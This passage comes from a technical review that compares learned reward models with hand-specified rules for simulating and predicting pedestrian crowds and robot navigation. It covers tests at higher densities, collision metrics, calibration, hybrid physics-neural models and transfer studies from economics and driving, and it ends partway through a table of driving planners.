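In some comparisons, a hand-specified model simulated the people. Henry, Vollmer and colleagues (2010), in *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments*, took their training paths from a crowd simulator. They learned weights for 17 features: four levels of crowding, twelve combinations of other people's relative direction and speed, and distance walked. They then tested the learned reward on three opposing streams of people, a pattern not in the training data.

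The robot that planned with the learned reward joined a stream of people going its way. Over six runs, its path was on average 0.9 away from a simulated person's path, compared with 1.4 for the shortest path (Henry and colleagues give no unit). The learned reward therefore carried over to a new pattern of flow, which few of the other studies tested.

The shortest path is a hand-set reward with a single term, and that term ignores other people. A hand-set reward that also penalised walking against the stream would have been a fairer test of the learned reward. The simulated people also chose their paths by minimising a cost that the simulator's designers had written. The experiment shows that an algorithm can recover something close to a written cost from behaviour, and that the result still holds when the flow changes. It can't show that written costs describe people badly, because the simulated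 people followed one exactly.

The same problem is more extreme in *Comparative Analysis of Human Movement Prediction* (Suzuki, 2018), which compared a learned reward with *space syntax*, a hand-specified method from urban planning that predicts how busy each street will be from how well it connects to other streets. Suzuki generated 400 artificial walks on one street map and learned a reward from 300 of them. On the remaining 100, the learned reward's predictions correlated at 0.49 with the number of people in each street, compared with 0.45 for space syntax.

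Every artificial walker took the shortest route between two random points. A hand-set reward that penalised only distance would therefore have predicted each route exactly, given its endpoints. On the map it was trained on, the learned reward narrowly beat a method with no walkers and no reward.

### A rule for a blocked doorway

Kathuria and colleagues compared their learned neural reward with hand-set rules of motion for guiding a robot through a narrow doorway. The task is hard for such rules because the simulated person never gives way. The first rule-based method followed the shortest path and used ORCA to avoid collisions. In 10 of 13 test cases, the robot and the person blocked each other until time ran out.

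The other competing method added a back-off rule. If the robot and the person had both moved less than 0.1 m in ten seconds, the robot returned to its starting point, waited for the person to pass, and tried again. This raised the success rate to about 82%. The plain neural reward also reached about 82%, and the version with the smoothness penalty reached 92%. With five runs of each case, or 65 in total, the version with the penalty succeeded in six or seven more runs than either of the other two.

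The robot with the learned reward was also faster. It had learned from demonstrations to wait to one side before a blockage formed, while the robot with the back-off rule backed off only after getting stuck. On average, the rule delayed the robot by about 30 seconds and the person by about 20.

Most of the rule's failures happened because the robot's starting position was itself in the person's way, so retreating there didn't help. This occurred in two of the 13 cases. A programmer could tell the robot to retreat to a clear spot beside the door instead, and the rule might well match the learned reward. But the programmer would first have to notice the problem, whereas the demonstrations already showed where to wait. Learning therefore has an advantage when people know how to behave but find it hard to say what they are doing.

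The test cases used the same doorway as the training data and differed only in where the robot and the person started and finished. The learned reward also didn't replace the written method. The winner combined a learned planner with ORCA, a hand-specified rule for avoiding collisions, which the robot still used to follow its planned path.

### A separate reward for each person

In most of these models, everyone has the same reward. Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, instead learned separate weights for each person, since some people are more careful or hurried than others. The weighted features were distance to the goal, distance to other people and effort. They compared this method with a single shared reward, following Gonon and Billard's approach, on the five ETH and UCY datasets, but did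 not include a hand-set baseline.

Averaged over those five sets, their figures give an ADE of 0.52 m for the shared reward and 0.22 m for separate ones. Uhlemann and colleagues measured 0.52 m for constant velocity on the same scenes, and Schöller and colleagues measured 0.39 m. On this evidence, a shared learned reward is no better than constant velocity, which conflicts with Gonon and Billard's own result. The teams prepared the data differently, so the conflict may not be real, but it still leaves some doubt about the win over constant velocity.

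The 0.22 m for separate rewards is close to the 0.20 m that Chandra and colleagues list for Trajectron++, a neural predictor. That 0.20 m looks like a best-of-many score, because Trajectron++ did no better than 0.27 m in Uhlemann and colleagues' test, even when scored on the best of twenty forecasts. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many forecasts their own method made.

Chandra and colleagues also report the lowest ADE of all the methods tested, 0.26 m, on their own recordings of a busy campus crossing. They combined 20 tracks in threes to make 500 samples and used 60% of the samples for training. Unless they split the tracks between training and test before combining them, nearly every track in the test had already appeared in training. Many of the people combined in a sample may also never have met, as in Karamouzas and colleagues' shuffled recordings. Each sample has only three people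 in an area of 40 m by 25 m, though Chandra and colleagues call the data dense.

Separate weights for each person would also be hard to use in a new place, where nobody's weights are known yet. A forecaster would have to estimate them from the first few seconds of each person's walk or use an average.

### The direct comparisons side by side

The kind of written rival is in brackets.

| Study | Learned reward | Written rival | What changed at test | Result | Main doubt |
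|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramón-Vigo and colleagues | Gaussian process, three features | Personal-space cost (hand-set reward) | Street scene | Learned better by 0.067 and 0.024 m/s | Similar scenes, single steps |
| Baghi and Dudek | Neural, risk features | Progress, arrival and contact (hand-set reward) | Recording; for Zara, also the place | Hand-set walker never learned to avoid collisions | Training may have failed, not the reward |
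| Henry and colleagues | Linear, 17 features | Shortest path (hand-set reward) | Pattern of flow | Learned closer, 0.9 against 1.4 | Simulated people; rival ignored the crowd |
| Gonon and Billard | Linear, four features | Constant velocity (rule of motion) | Mall to campus | Learned more accurate; 4 and 0 collisions against 38 | Goals inferred from later movement |
| Older method that Gonon and Billard compared with theirs | Linear, whole group | Social force and RVO (rules of motion) | Nothing | Learned more accurate | Same places in training and test |
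| Kathuria and colleagues | Neural, from images and paths | ORCA with back-off (rule of motion) | Starts and goals | 92% success against 82% | One doorway; learned robot also used ORCA |
| Suzuki | Linear | Space syntax (no reward or walkers) | Nothing | Correlation 0.49 against 0.45 | Artificial shortest-path walkers |

Only three of the seven rivals were hand-set rewards, and one of those did not account for other people. The test conditions also differed only modestly from the training conditions. None of these studies was designed to test a learned reward in a crowd much denser than the one it was learned from. None gave every member of a large crowd the same learned reward and ran the simulation for minutes, and none tested what happens when people's preferences change.

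The missing controlled comparison of learned and hand-set rewards would be fairly easy to run with Gonon and Billard's work, because their code is public and their reward has only four weights. Someone could choose the weights by hand without looking at the campus data, keep everything else the same, and test both rewards on the 99 campus samples.

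## What happens in denser crowds and longer simulations?

Engineers who plan stadium exits need to know how long a full crowd will take to leave and where people will get stuck, which they can't learn from an accurate five-second forecast. None of the models in the following comparisons learned a reward. In simulations of about a minute, the 1995 social force model had smaller position errors and fewer collisions than three neural predictors. Hybrids that combine a hand-written force law with a neural network had even smaller errors, though not always fewer collisions. In short forecasts of dense crowds, neural predictors come closest to people's true positions but often predict that people will walk into each other.

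### Why a small error can mean little

Displacement error shrinks in a dense crowd because people move less. Suppose a model predicts that nobody moves. Its average error over the standard twelve steps is 3.4 m on a quiet street where people walk at 1.3 m/s. The error falls to 0.8 m in a packed corridor where they shuffle at 0.3 m/s, even though the model is no better at predicting movement there.

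Alia, Chraibi and Seyfried (2025) found a similar pattern in recordings of a festival crowd in Lyon (*Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*). They sorted the scenes into four density levels and trained a separate Social LSTM on each. From the sparsest level to the densest, the average error fell from 0.50 m to 0.26 m, but the share of predicted paths with a collision rose from 41% to 51%.

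Displacement error can also be too strict. If two simulated people swap places in a queue to leave a stadium, the error goes up even though the stadium empties just as fast.

If two predicted paths overlap after four seconds, the overlap can also be ignored in a forecast, but a closed-loop simulation has to continue with two people in the same spot, which rarely happens in the training data. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation* describes a related problem with a robot whose learned pedestrian predictor reduced forecast errors by up to 76% in sparse scenes. In real-world use, the robot's performance didn't match the forecast scores because the predictor's forecasts were broader and more cautious.

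### What to measure instead

The most basic check is whether simulated people slow down as much as real people do when it gets crowded. Researchers plot speed against density and call the curve the *fundamental diagram*. It determines how many people get through a passage, because the flow in people per second is

$$J = \rho\, v\, b$$

where $\rho$ is the density, $v$ the average speed and $b$ the width. In a corridor 4 m wide, one person per square metre walking at 1 m/s gives a flow of 4 people per second. Suppose the density triples and the speed drops to 0.25 m/s. The flow is then only 3 people per second. A model whose walkers kept going at 1 m/s would predict 12, and anyone who trusted it would badly underestimate the time needed to evacuate. Flow through a bottleneck is a harder version of the same test, because people also have to merge and can block each other at the door.

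Lanes are easy to see but need a number too. One way is to divide the corridor into narrow strips along its length and count the people walking each way in every strip, $n_1$ and $n_2$. The average of

$$\left(\frac{n_1 - n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\right)^2$$

is 1 if every strip is one-way and 0 if every strip is evenly mixed.

Researchers usually count a collision when circles with a radius of 0.2 m drawn around two people overlap. Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux (2023), in *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities*, found that real people also "collide" by this measure. In sparse scenes, the overlaps often came from groups walking close together. In dense corridors, overlaps were common at a radius of 0.2 m but almost never occurred at 0.1 m. A good simulation should therefore match the real crowd's collision rate, even when that rate is above zero.

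Korbmacher and colleagues proposed a measure that depends less on the assumed size of a body. For each person $i$ at each step $t$, they find the shortest time to collision with anyone, $\tau_i(t)$, and cap it at 12 seconds. The score is the inverse of the average over $N$ people and $T$ steps:

$$\text{ITTC} = \frac{NT}{\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \min(\tau_i(t),\, 12)}$$

The score is 0.17 when people are on average 6 seconds from a collision and 0.5 when they are on average 2 seconds from one. Unlike a count of overlaps, it distinguishes two people brushing shoulders from two people about to collide head-on.

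Real crowds are also chaotic, so even an excellent simulator won't reproduce a recording path by path. In *A Statistical Similarity Measure for Aggregate Crowd Dynamics* (2012), Guy, van den Berg and colleagues therefore scored each simulator by the spread of its errors. Their method estimates the crowd's true state from the noisy recording, has the simulator predict the next step from that state, and estimates the spread of the errors. It repeats this several times because a better estimate of the errors improves the estimate of the true state. The score is the entropy of the errors, and lower is better. If the errors in one direction follow a bell curve, doubling their spread raises the entropy by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Because the simulator starts each step from an estimate of the real crowd, a low score doesn't rule out drift over a long run.

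*Trending Paths* (Wang et al.) compares whole routes instead. Its algorithm finds the common path patterns in a real crowd and in a simulated one, then measures how similar the two sets are. This can detect when simulated people each walk plausibly but choose the wrong exits.

### Up to three people per square metre

Korbmacher and colleagues used several of these measures to compare five models at average densities from 0.13 to 3.0 people per square metre. The sparse scenes came from the ETH and UCY recordings, and the dense ones came from experiments by the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich in which people walked both ways through a corridor 4 m wide. Each model used 3.6 seconds of movement to predict the next 4.8.

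The hand-specified models had a fair chance, because an algorithm fitted their parameters to the training data by minimising displacement error. For the social force model, these were the preferred velocity, the repulsion and the reaction time. For ORCA, they were the reaction time and the distance at which agents take notice of each other. In the Jülich corridor, the models did as follows:

| Model | Position error over 4.8 s | Collisions |
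|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Higher than both networks' | The most |
| Social force | Higher than both networks', but falls as density rises | Closest to the real crowd's rate |
| ORCA | Very high above 2 people per square metre | None |
| Plain LSTM | The lowest | Fewer than Social LSTM |
| Social LSTM | Low, but rises with density | More than the plain LSTM |

ORCA's results show why a collision count alone is not enough to judge a model. Above two people per square metre, its agents tend to freeze because they can find no safe velocity. They never collide, but they also make no progress, which would be a serious error in an evacuation study. Fitting ORCA's two parameters to the data didn't solve the problem.

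The networks have the opposite fault. Social LSTM receives information about neighbours, yet in dense scenes it was less accurate and had more collisions than a plain LSTM without that information. On the time-to-collision measure, it sometimes did worse than even a constant-velocity model. This is probably because training rewarded only closeness to the true path and did not directly penalise collisions.

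Korbmacher and colleagues added a term to Social LSTM's training objective that penalises short times to collision. In sparse scenes, this halved the number of collisions without raising the displacement error. In dense scenes, it cut collisions by 20% and lowered the error slightly. One hand-written term therefore made up for part of what the network had failed to learn from thousands of paths.

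The collision percentages are hard to compare between densities because the formula, as printed, counts a whole scene as a failure if any two people in it overlap. Ten people form 45 pairs and forty people form 780, so the percentage tends to rise with the size of the crowd even if each pair is no more likely to overlap. Comparisons between models in the same scenes don't have this problem.

Korbmacher and colleagues also held back 15% of their data for testing, so the test crowds resembled the training crowds. Their experiment therefore measures how well the models predict movement at high density, but not at densities missing from the training data. This way of splitting the data may also explain why both networks beat constant velocity on nearly all the ETH and UCY sets. When the test scene was new, constant velocity had the lowest single-forecast error on those sets.

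### Training on every density at once

If density is such a problem, the obvious remedy is to train on more of it. Alia and colleagues' recordings cover 0.2 to 2.2 people per square metre on one square, Place des Terreaux. Besides the four separate networks, they trained one on all the densities together. These are the results for the ordinary Social LSTM over four seconds:

| Test scenes | ADE, trained on that density (m) | ADE, trained on all (m) | Collisions, trained on that density | Collisions, trained on all |
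|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.499 | 0.402 | 40.6% | 41.6% |
| Medium | 0.345 | 0.281 | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| High | 0.241 | 0.224 | 33.8% | 36.9% |
| Very high | 0.259 | 0.212 | 51.3% | 57.4% |

At every density level, mixed training reduced the displacement error, which the training objective measured. This is unsurprising, since the mixed set had 5,773 training samples and the sparsest set only 440. But collisions, which the objective left out, barely changed in the two sparser sets and became more common in the two denser ones.

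Some of these collisions are false, because Alia and colleagues counted any two people less than 0.4 m apart as colliding, and real people in a packed square stand closer than that. They therefore designed a penalty that uses a body size estimated from how closely people stand in each scene. For the network trained on all densities, this penalty reduced the share of predicted paths with collisions from 39.3% to 29.9% and slightly reduced the displacement error, from 0.257 m to 0.248 m.

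Alia and colleagues describe the results at each level as strong generalisation, but the mixed training set contained all four levels, and every test scene came from the same square. They did not test a hand-specified model. A collision rate near 30% is far above what Liang and Lee reached with their collision penalties, although they used a laboratory corridor, which isn't directly comparable with a festival square.

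### When a calibrated number stops fitting

The Lyon study also contains evidence against fixed, readable parameters. In one version of the penalty, Alia and colleagues set the radius of a body to 0.2 m in every scene. Collisions fell at every density level. Displacement errors fell at low and medium density but rose at high and very high density, because the network now placed people further apart than they really were. In one crowded scene shown in the paper, a radius of 0.163 m fits better.

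The best weight for their adaptive penalty also varied with density. It was 0.01 in the two sparser sets, 0.001 at high density and 0.002 at very high density. These weights apply to a network's training objective, not to a crowd simulator, but most hand-specified models also have a body radius parameter, and a value calibrated on a quiet street is likely to work poorly in a packed square.

The exponent in Karamouzas and colleagues' time-to-collision law, however, barely changed between sparse and dense crowds. It may be more stable than a body radius because it describes how people react to a coming collision, while a body radius stands in for several things, such as shoulder width, posture and how much contact people will tolerate.

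Researchers who compare models face a related problem, since a bad score can come from bad parameters and not from a bad model. *Optimization based pedestrian model calibration for evaluation* asks what a result means if the tested model wasn't performing at its best. Wolinski, Guy and colleagues (2014), in *Parameter Estimation and Comparative Evaluation of Crowd Simulations*, answered by calibrating every model before comparing any of them. For a simulator $f$ and reference data $z$, they look for the parameters

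$$p^* = \arg\min_p\; \text{dist}\big(f(z, p),\, z\big)$$

and call one model better than another only if it comes closer to the data at its own best setting. The user chooses the distance. It can compare positions, path lengths or the gaps between people, or it can compare properties of the whole crowd, such as swirling motion or the relation between speed and density.

Wolinski and colleagues tried this on a simple crossing of two pedestrians. With default parameters, none of the simulators reproduced how the two people avoided each other. After calibration, only one did, a model in which agents steer by simulated vision. The social force model and the successor to RVO were also among the models studied. Both kinds of model produce convincing lanes in a full corridor, so a model can get lanes right and still get a single encounter wrong. Conversely, Wolinski and colleagues point out that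 methods which copy pieces of real paths make each piece realistic, but this doesn't ensure that the whole crowd is realistic.

This kind of calibration makes a comparison fairer, but doesn't show that the parameters will work elsewhere. Wolinski and colleagues fitted separate values for every person. Their version of ORCA has four parameters, so a scene with 24 people has 96 numbers to fit. They also scored the model on the same recording they used to fit it. A planner simulating next year's festival has no recording of the people who will come.

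The choice of distance also matters. If a modeller fits only the time a room takes to empty, agents that walk too fast but jam too long at the door could match it perfectly, and the error would appear only when somebody widened the door. A modeller who wants to use one set of parameters for several buildings should therefore fit speeds and densities as well as the emptying time, and hold out at least one flow for testing.

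### A force law whose parameters a network sets

If the right parameters depend on the situation, a network could choose them afresh at every moment. Yue, Manocha and Wang (2022), in *Human Trajectory Prediction via Neural Social Physics*, built such a model on the social force law. Their model, called NSP, gives each walker the acceleration

$$a = \frac{v_{\text{des}} - v}{\tau} + \sum_j k_j\, e^{-d_j/r}\, n_j + F_{\text{env}}$$

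The sum covers the people nearby. Neighbour $j$, at distance $d_j$, pushes the walker away in direction $n_j$. The reach $r$ is fixed. The last term is a repulsion from obstacles. Helbing and Molnár gave everyone the same relaxation time $\tau$. In NSP, one network computes $\tau$ from the walker's movement and goal, and another computes a strength $k_j$ for each neighbour within limits set by the designers. A third network adds random variation.

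The hand-written formula should help in unfamiliar crowds. The network may get the strength of a neighbour's repulsion wrong, but as long as the limits keep $k_j$ positive, it can't turn repulsion into attraction, as an ordinary neural predictor could.

Yue and colleagues ran the clearest test here of a density higher than in the training data. They placed 32 simulated people in the Zara2 scene, where the recordings show at most 14 at once, and 50 in a Stanford Drone Dataset scene, where the recordings show at most 11. They compared their model with two neural predictors, Y-Net and S-CSR. The table gives the share of predicted paths with a collision, averaged over three runs at the higher density.

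| Model | Zara2, recorded crowd | Zara2, 32 people | Drone dataset, recorded crowds | Drone scene, 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSP | 0.66% | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.6% |
| Y-Net | 1.31% | 2.0% | 0.47% | 3.2% |
| S-CSR | 1.31% | 2.5% | 0.42% | 2.0% |

The three models performed almost equally well on the recorded drone footage. Their performance diverged only at higher densities, as we would expect if the hand-specified repulsion was helping.

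The test has weaknesses, though. Yue and colleagues chose the starting points and goals at random, so there were no real paths to compare with, and a model that froze like ORCA would have scored perfectly. The competing models need 3.2 seconds of past movement as input, which NSP generated, so they had to continue paths that reflected NSP's assumptions about how people walk. Yue and colleagues also left out the plain social force model, so the test can't show whether the networks inside NSP improved on the old formula at high density.

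The crowd wasn't very dense either. Korbmacher and colleagues list a maximum of 0.48 people per square metre for Zara2. If that figure corresponds to the 14 people, 32 people would make roughly 1.1 per square metre, about a third of the density in the fullest Jülich corridor. Yue and colleagues expect that very dense crowds will need a different kind of physical model.

On ordinary prediction, NSP had an average displacement error of 6.52 pixels on the drone footage, compared with 7.85 for Y-Net, both for the best of twenty guesses. When Yue and colleagues removed the repulsion from people and obstacles and kept just the pull of the goal, the error rose only to 6.57. A researcher who judged the model by this score alone might have deleted the forces that prevent collisions.

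NSP's pull towards the goal could cause trouble in a long simulation, because the model sets the desired speed to the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. Someone with 4 m to go and 4 seconds left has a desired speed of 1 m/s. If other people block the way for 2 seconds, it doubles to 2 m/s. In a queue, everyone would push harder as their deadlines approached. The user also has to supply an arrival time for each person, which is often what an evacuation study is meant to find out.

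### A minute of simulation

*Social Physics Informed Diffusion Model for Crowd Simulation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested longer runs. Its model, SPDiff, keeps the social force model's pull towards the destination but replaces the repulsion with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from data. At each step, the network starts from random numbers and removes noise in stages until it has an acceleration for each person. The simulator then moves everyone and repeats the process from their new positions.

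The design includes two precautions against familiar failures. The predicted interaction forces rotate with the scene, so this part of the model can't learn a preferred walking direction the way the networks at the Hotel did. During training, the model also runs for several steps on its own output, which penalises errors that build up. Without the second precaution, training on the UCY data didn't converge.

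Chen and colleagues used 300 seconds of video from Grand Central station in New York (GC) and 216 seconds from UCY. They trained on the earlier part of each video and tested on roughly the last minute. The models they compared against included two hand-specified ones, the social force model and a *cellular automaton*, in which people move between the squares of a grid.

| Model | Kind | GC: position error | GC: collisions | UCY: position error | UCY: collisions |
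|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automaton | Hand-specified | 2.71 | 1,492 | 8.34 | 4,504 |
| Social force | Hand-specified | 1.26 | 622 | 2.54 | 434 |
| PECNet | Neural predictor | 2.07 | 1,142 | 3.97 | 1,092 |
| Social-STGCNN | Neural predictor | 8.16 | 2,076 | 7.51 | 1,348 |
| MID | Neural predictor | 8.43 | 1,620 | 8.29 | 1,076 |
| PCS | Hybrid | 1.03 | 764 | 2.31 | 238 |
| NSP | Hybrid | 0.99 | 734 | 2.40 | 380 |
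| SPDiff | Hybrid | 0.91 | 810 | 1.88 | 372 |

The social force model beat all three neural predictors on both measures in both places. This is one of the better results for a hand-specified model, on a task that resembles what crowd simulators are used for. But the predictors' developers designed them for forecasts of a few seconds, not long runs. Being written by hand also isn't enough to make a model accurate. The cellular automaton is hand-specified too, and it had by far the most collisions at UCY and larger position errors than PECNet in both places.

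SPDiff's position error was about 27% lower than the social force model's. SPDiff had 14% fewer collisions at UCY but 30% more at Grand Central. Chen and colleagues took the figures for both hand-specified models from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the models, so small differences deserve little weight. The raw counts also don't include how many "collisions" the real crowds had by the same definition.

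When Chen and colleagues removed the written physics formula from SPDiff, its position error rose from 0.91 to 3.31 at Grand Central and from 1.88 to 3.54 at UCY. The reduced version also lost the module through which the network receives information about other people, so these increases don't show how much the formula alone contributed. A fairer test would keep all the inputs and remove only the formula.

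The runs relied more on recorded data than a planner's would. The simulation gave each person the real person's destination and placed them at their true endpoint at their last appearance, which removed some of the accumulated error. The training and test periods came from the same places, with no deliberate change in density. Chen and colleagues did find that training SPDiff on 5% of the UCY training samples, rather than all of them, raised its position error by at most 2.5%. They also report that the version trained on Grand Central data worked well on scenes from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which is some evidence of transfer to new places but not to denser crowds.

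### Robots that switch between planners

A hybrid can switch between two models instead of blending them into one formula. Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, used a conventional robot planner and switched to a learned one only when they expected the conventional one to fail. The conventional planner, move_base, finds a route with a low total penalty on a map of hand-set penalties. The learned planner copies human behaviour directly, without a reward function.

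They first compared four conventional planners, all on default settings, with 8.7 hours of recordings in which people had steered robots around a university campus in Texas. The best planner, move_base, planned a path within 1 m of the human driver's in over 80% of situations, although it was the only one with no special treatment of people. In about 5% of situations, the planners' paths were more than 3 m from the driver's. A typical example was a queue across the robot's path, which a person would approach slowly, expecting others to make room.

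The 80% figure somewhat overstates performance because Raj and colleagues measured the largest gap between the two paths and ignored timing. A robot that took the right route without stopping for anyone could get a perfect score.

They then staged encounters in a laboratory that differed from the campus recordings. The learned planner had been better than move_base on campus, but it did much worse in the laboratory, while move_base did as well as before. The hybrid switches from move_base to the learned planner when a classifier predicts that move_base will stray too far from what a person would do. It roughly matched the better planner in each setting.

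Raj and colleagues also tried all three on two real robots, one wheeled and one legged, in three situations: a head-on approach, an intersection and a narrow doorway. Participants rated the robot's behaviour out of five. Across the six combinations of robot and situation, the hybrid averaged 3.8, move_base 3.4 and the learned planner 3.2. The hybrid scored best in four of the six. It improved most on move_base when the wheeled robot met someone head-on, scoring 4.0 against 2.7 because it moved aside early. At the doorway, the wheeled robot did slightly better with move_base alone.

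For safety, the robot also switched back to the hand-written planner, move_base, for a few seconds when it came too close to an obstacle. Raj and colleagues had to set the distance, the delay and the switching rules separately for each robot and location, so this hybrid needs recalibrating too. Their classifier was trained on the same campus recordings as the learned planner it controls, and in an unfamiliar place it could fail to detect that move_base is about to make a mistake. Each trial was an encounter with one person, so nobody yet knows how well the switching would work in a crowd.

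## Why does the simpler model win where it wins?

A simple model tends to win in a new setting when its hand-specified form still holds there and the flexible model's training data didn't cover the situations that come up. If that form is wrong in the new setting, the simple model can do much worse than a flexible one. The crowd studies fit this explanation but can't test it well, because they rarely varied one factor at a time. Studies of gambling choices and self-driving cars provide better tests.

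### Where errors come from

Let $f(x)$ be people's true average response in situation $x$, such as how hard they push away from somebody at a given distance. A researcher fits a model $\hat{f}$ to a limited set of recordings. Let $f^*$ be the model that the same method would produce from unlimited recordings of the same kind. For any observed response $y$,

$$y - \hat{f} = (f - f^*) + (f^* - \hat{f}) + (y - f)$$

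The first part is *misspecification*, which more data of the same kind can't remove. The second is *estimation error*, which comes from having limited data. The third is noise, the variation between people and moments that nobody could predict from $x$. If $\hat{f}$ equals $f^*$ on average over possible training sets, the squared errors simply add up:

$$E_Q[(y - \hat{f})^2] = E_Q[(f - f^*)^2] + E_Q[(f^* - \hat{f})^2] + \sigma_Q^2$$

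Here $Q$ is the mix of situations in the test. Usually, a hand-specified model has more misspecification and a flexible one has more estimation error. Fitting keeps both errors small in the situations the recordings cover, but not elsewhere, so when $Q$ changes they can grow by very different amounts, depending on the model. Noise can change too, but it adds the same amount of error to every model that uses the same inputs.

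A new place can also change $f$ itself, as when people pass on the left instead of the right. Both kinds of model are then wrong about how people behave, and the form of either model does little to reduce the error.

### A right formula and a wrong one

Suppose the true repulsion between two walkers $d$ metres apart is $2e^{-d}$ m/s². A researcher measures it without error at 1, 2 and 3 m, getting 0.74, 0.27 and 0.10 m/s², and then needs its value at 0.4 m, in a denser crowd.

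| Model | Points used | Prediction at 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| *Truth* | | *1.34* |
| Exponential, $a e^{-bd}$ | All three | 1.34 |
| Quadratic | All three | 1.16 |
| Power law, $a d^{-b}$ | 1 m and 2 m | 2.76 |

The quadratic represents a flexible model with no theory of repulsion. It fits the data perfectly, but its prediction at 0.4 m is 14% too low. More measurements at the same three distances wouldn't change that, so all of this error comes from misspecification. The power law is as short and readable as the exponential, but its prediction is twice the true value.

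The researcher could have caught the mistake by checking the power law against the measurement at 3 m, where it predicts 0.15 and the measured value is 0.10. An exponential fitted to the first two points would have matched the third exactly. A hand-specified formula needs to be tested on data outside the range it was fitted to, just as a network does.

When measurements are noisy, a model with the correct form can predict worse than one with a slightly wrong form. If each measurement has an error with standard deviation $s$, the quadratic's prediction has a standard deviation of about $2.6s$ at 0.4 m, compared with $0.85s$ at 1.5 m, which lies between the data points. The exponential's is about $3.6s$ at 0.4 m, because a small error in $b$ changes the prediction a lot at short range. Once $s$ exceeds roughly 0.07 m/s², the quadratic has the smaller expected error at 0.4 m, even though its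 form is slightly wrong. If the researcher already knows $b$ from other experiments and fits only the strength, the exponential's standard deviation there falls to $1.7s$. Much of the practical value of a hand-specified model may therefore come from parameters that researchers have already measured.

### What favours a written form

Models with little to estimate do better when data is scarce. When Schöller and colleagues tried networks larger than their small feed-forward one, the larger networks overfitted and predicted worse in new scenes. Linear regression, a learned model that can fit only very simple patterns, had an average displacement error of 0.48 m, compared with 0.74 m for the feed-forward network and 0.99 m for the plain LSTM. They attribute its lead to its inflexibility. But nearly all of that lead came from the Hotel scene. Averaged over the other four sets, the errors were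 0.51, 0.53 and 0.51 m respectively. Inflexibility therefore helped mainly by preventing the model from learning the usual walking direction, which was different at the Hotel. Since linear regression isn't based on a theory of how people walk, human knowledge of pedestrians can't explain why it beat the two networks.

The simpler model's success also depends on whether its written form holds beyond the data. The exponent in the time-to-collision law carried over to a much denser crowd, but a fixed body radius didn't, although both are readable.

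Hand-written laws also often have useful symmetries. For example, a force that depends only on relative positions rotates with the scene. But designers can build the same symmetry into a network, so this advantage isn't specific to hand-written models.

### Predicting how people value gambles

Economists often ask people what sure payment they would accept instead of a gamble. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) collected such answers from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. They fitted models to one group's answers and used them to predict another's.

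Some of the models were economic theories. *Expected utility theory*, in the version they used, has one parameter, for how much people dislike risk. *Cumulative prospect theory* has four, and also accounts for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. The competing models were two machine-learning methods with no theory of choice: a *random forest*, which averages many decision trees, and *kernel regression*, which predicts from similar past cases.

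When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the models within the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but the gap was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

They then tested each model on a different group and divided its error by the lowest error any model achieved when fitted directly to that group. Over the middle 90% of group pairs, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often transferred well, but its failures were much worse than prospect theory's.

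The theories' advantage over the machine-learning methods appeared only when the gambles changed. Andrews and colleagues could test the effect of changing the people because one of the papers had put almost exactly the same 27 gambles to people in 30 countries. Between those countries, the transfer errors of the theories and the machine-learning methods were indistinguishable. This is evidence against the explanation that the random forest did worse because it had learned the quirks of one group of people.

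Prospect theory's advantage over the random forest was largest when the training gambles varied least. In three groups, every gamble offered the same two prizes and only the probabilities differed. When one of these groups supplied the training data, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times otherwise.

Andrews and colleagues use a small example to show why. Suppose someone values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory can fit this answer exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for everything. The next gamble offers a 10% chance of $20 and pays $10 otherwise, and the person values it at $11. Expected utility theory predicts a little under $11. The tree still predicts $3, although the gamble always pays at least $10. The theory's formula guarantees that a gamble's value lies between its smallest and largest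 prizes, while the tree would have to learn this from data.

Training on a single group is a severe test for machine learning. When Andrews and colleagues used three groups, the gap narrowed.

Both theories in the study assign a utility to each prize, with parameters fitted to people's choices, so they resemble a learned reward with very few weights. Their competitors were learned predictors with no reward. The result therefore supports specifying a model's structure by hand and learning its parameters, but it gives no reason to prefer a reward with hand-chosen weights.

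### A rule-based driver

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) compares driving programs in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. nuPlan's *open-loop* test measures how close a program's planned path is to the human driver's over the next eight seconds. Its *closed-loop* test lets the program drive for 15 seconds and scores it on safety, progress, comfort and keeping to the speed limit. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or react to the program's car.

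The oldest competitor was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Helbing and two colleagues published in 2000. It follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration to

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

where $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v$ the speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ the safe gap. The exponent $\delta$ controls how early the car eases off as it nears the target speed. When the gap shrinks to $s^*$, the last term cancels the whole urge to accelerate.

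Dauner and colleagues extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed. It runs IDM with five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates the 15 resulting plans for four seconds, and picks the one that scores highest on a hand-written scale. It predicts other traffic with the constant velocity model. PDM-Closed therefore maximises a hand-set reward, while its competitors are learned predictors that imitate human drivers. All scores are out of 100.

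| Planner | Kind | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned predictor | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned predictor | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned predictor | 64 | 73 | 72 |
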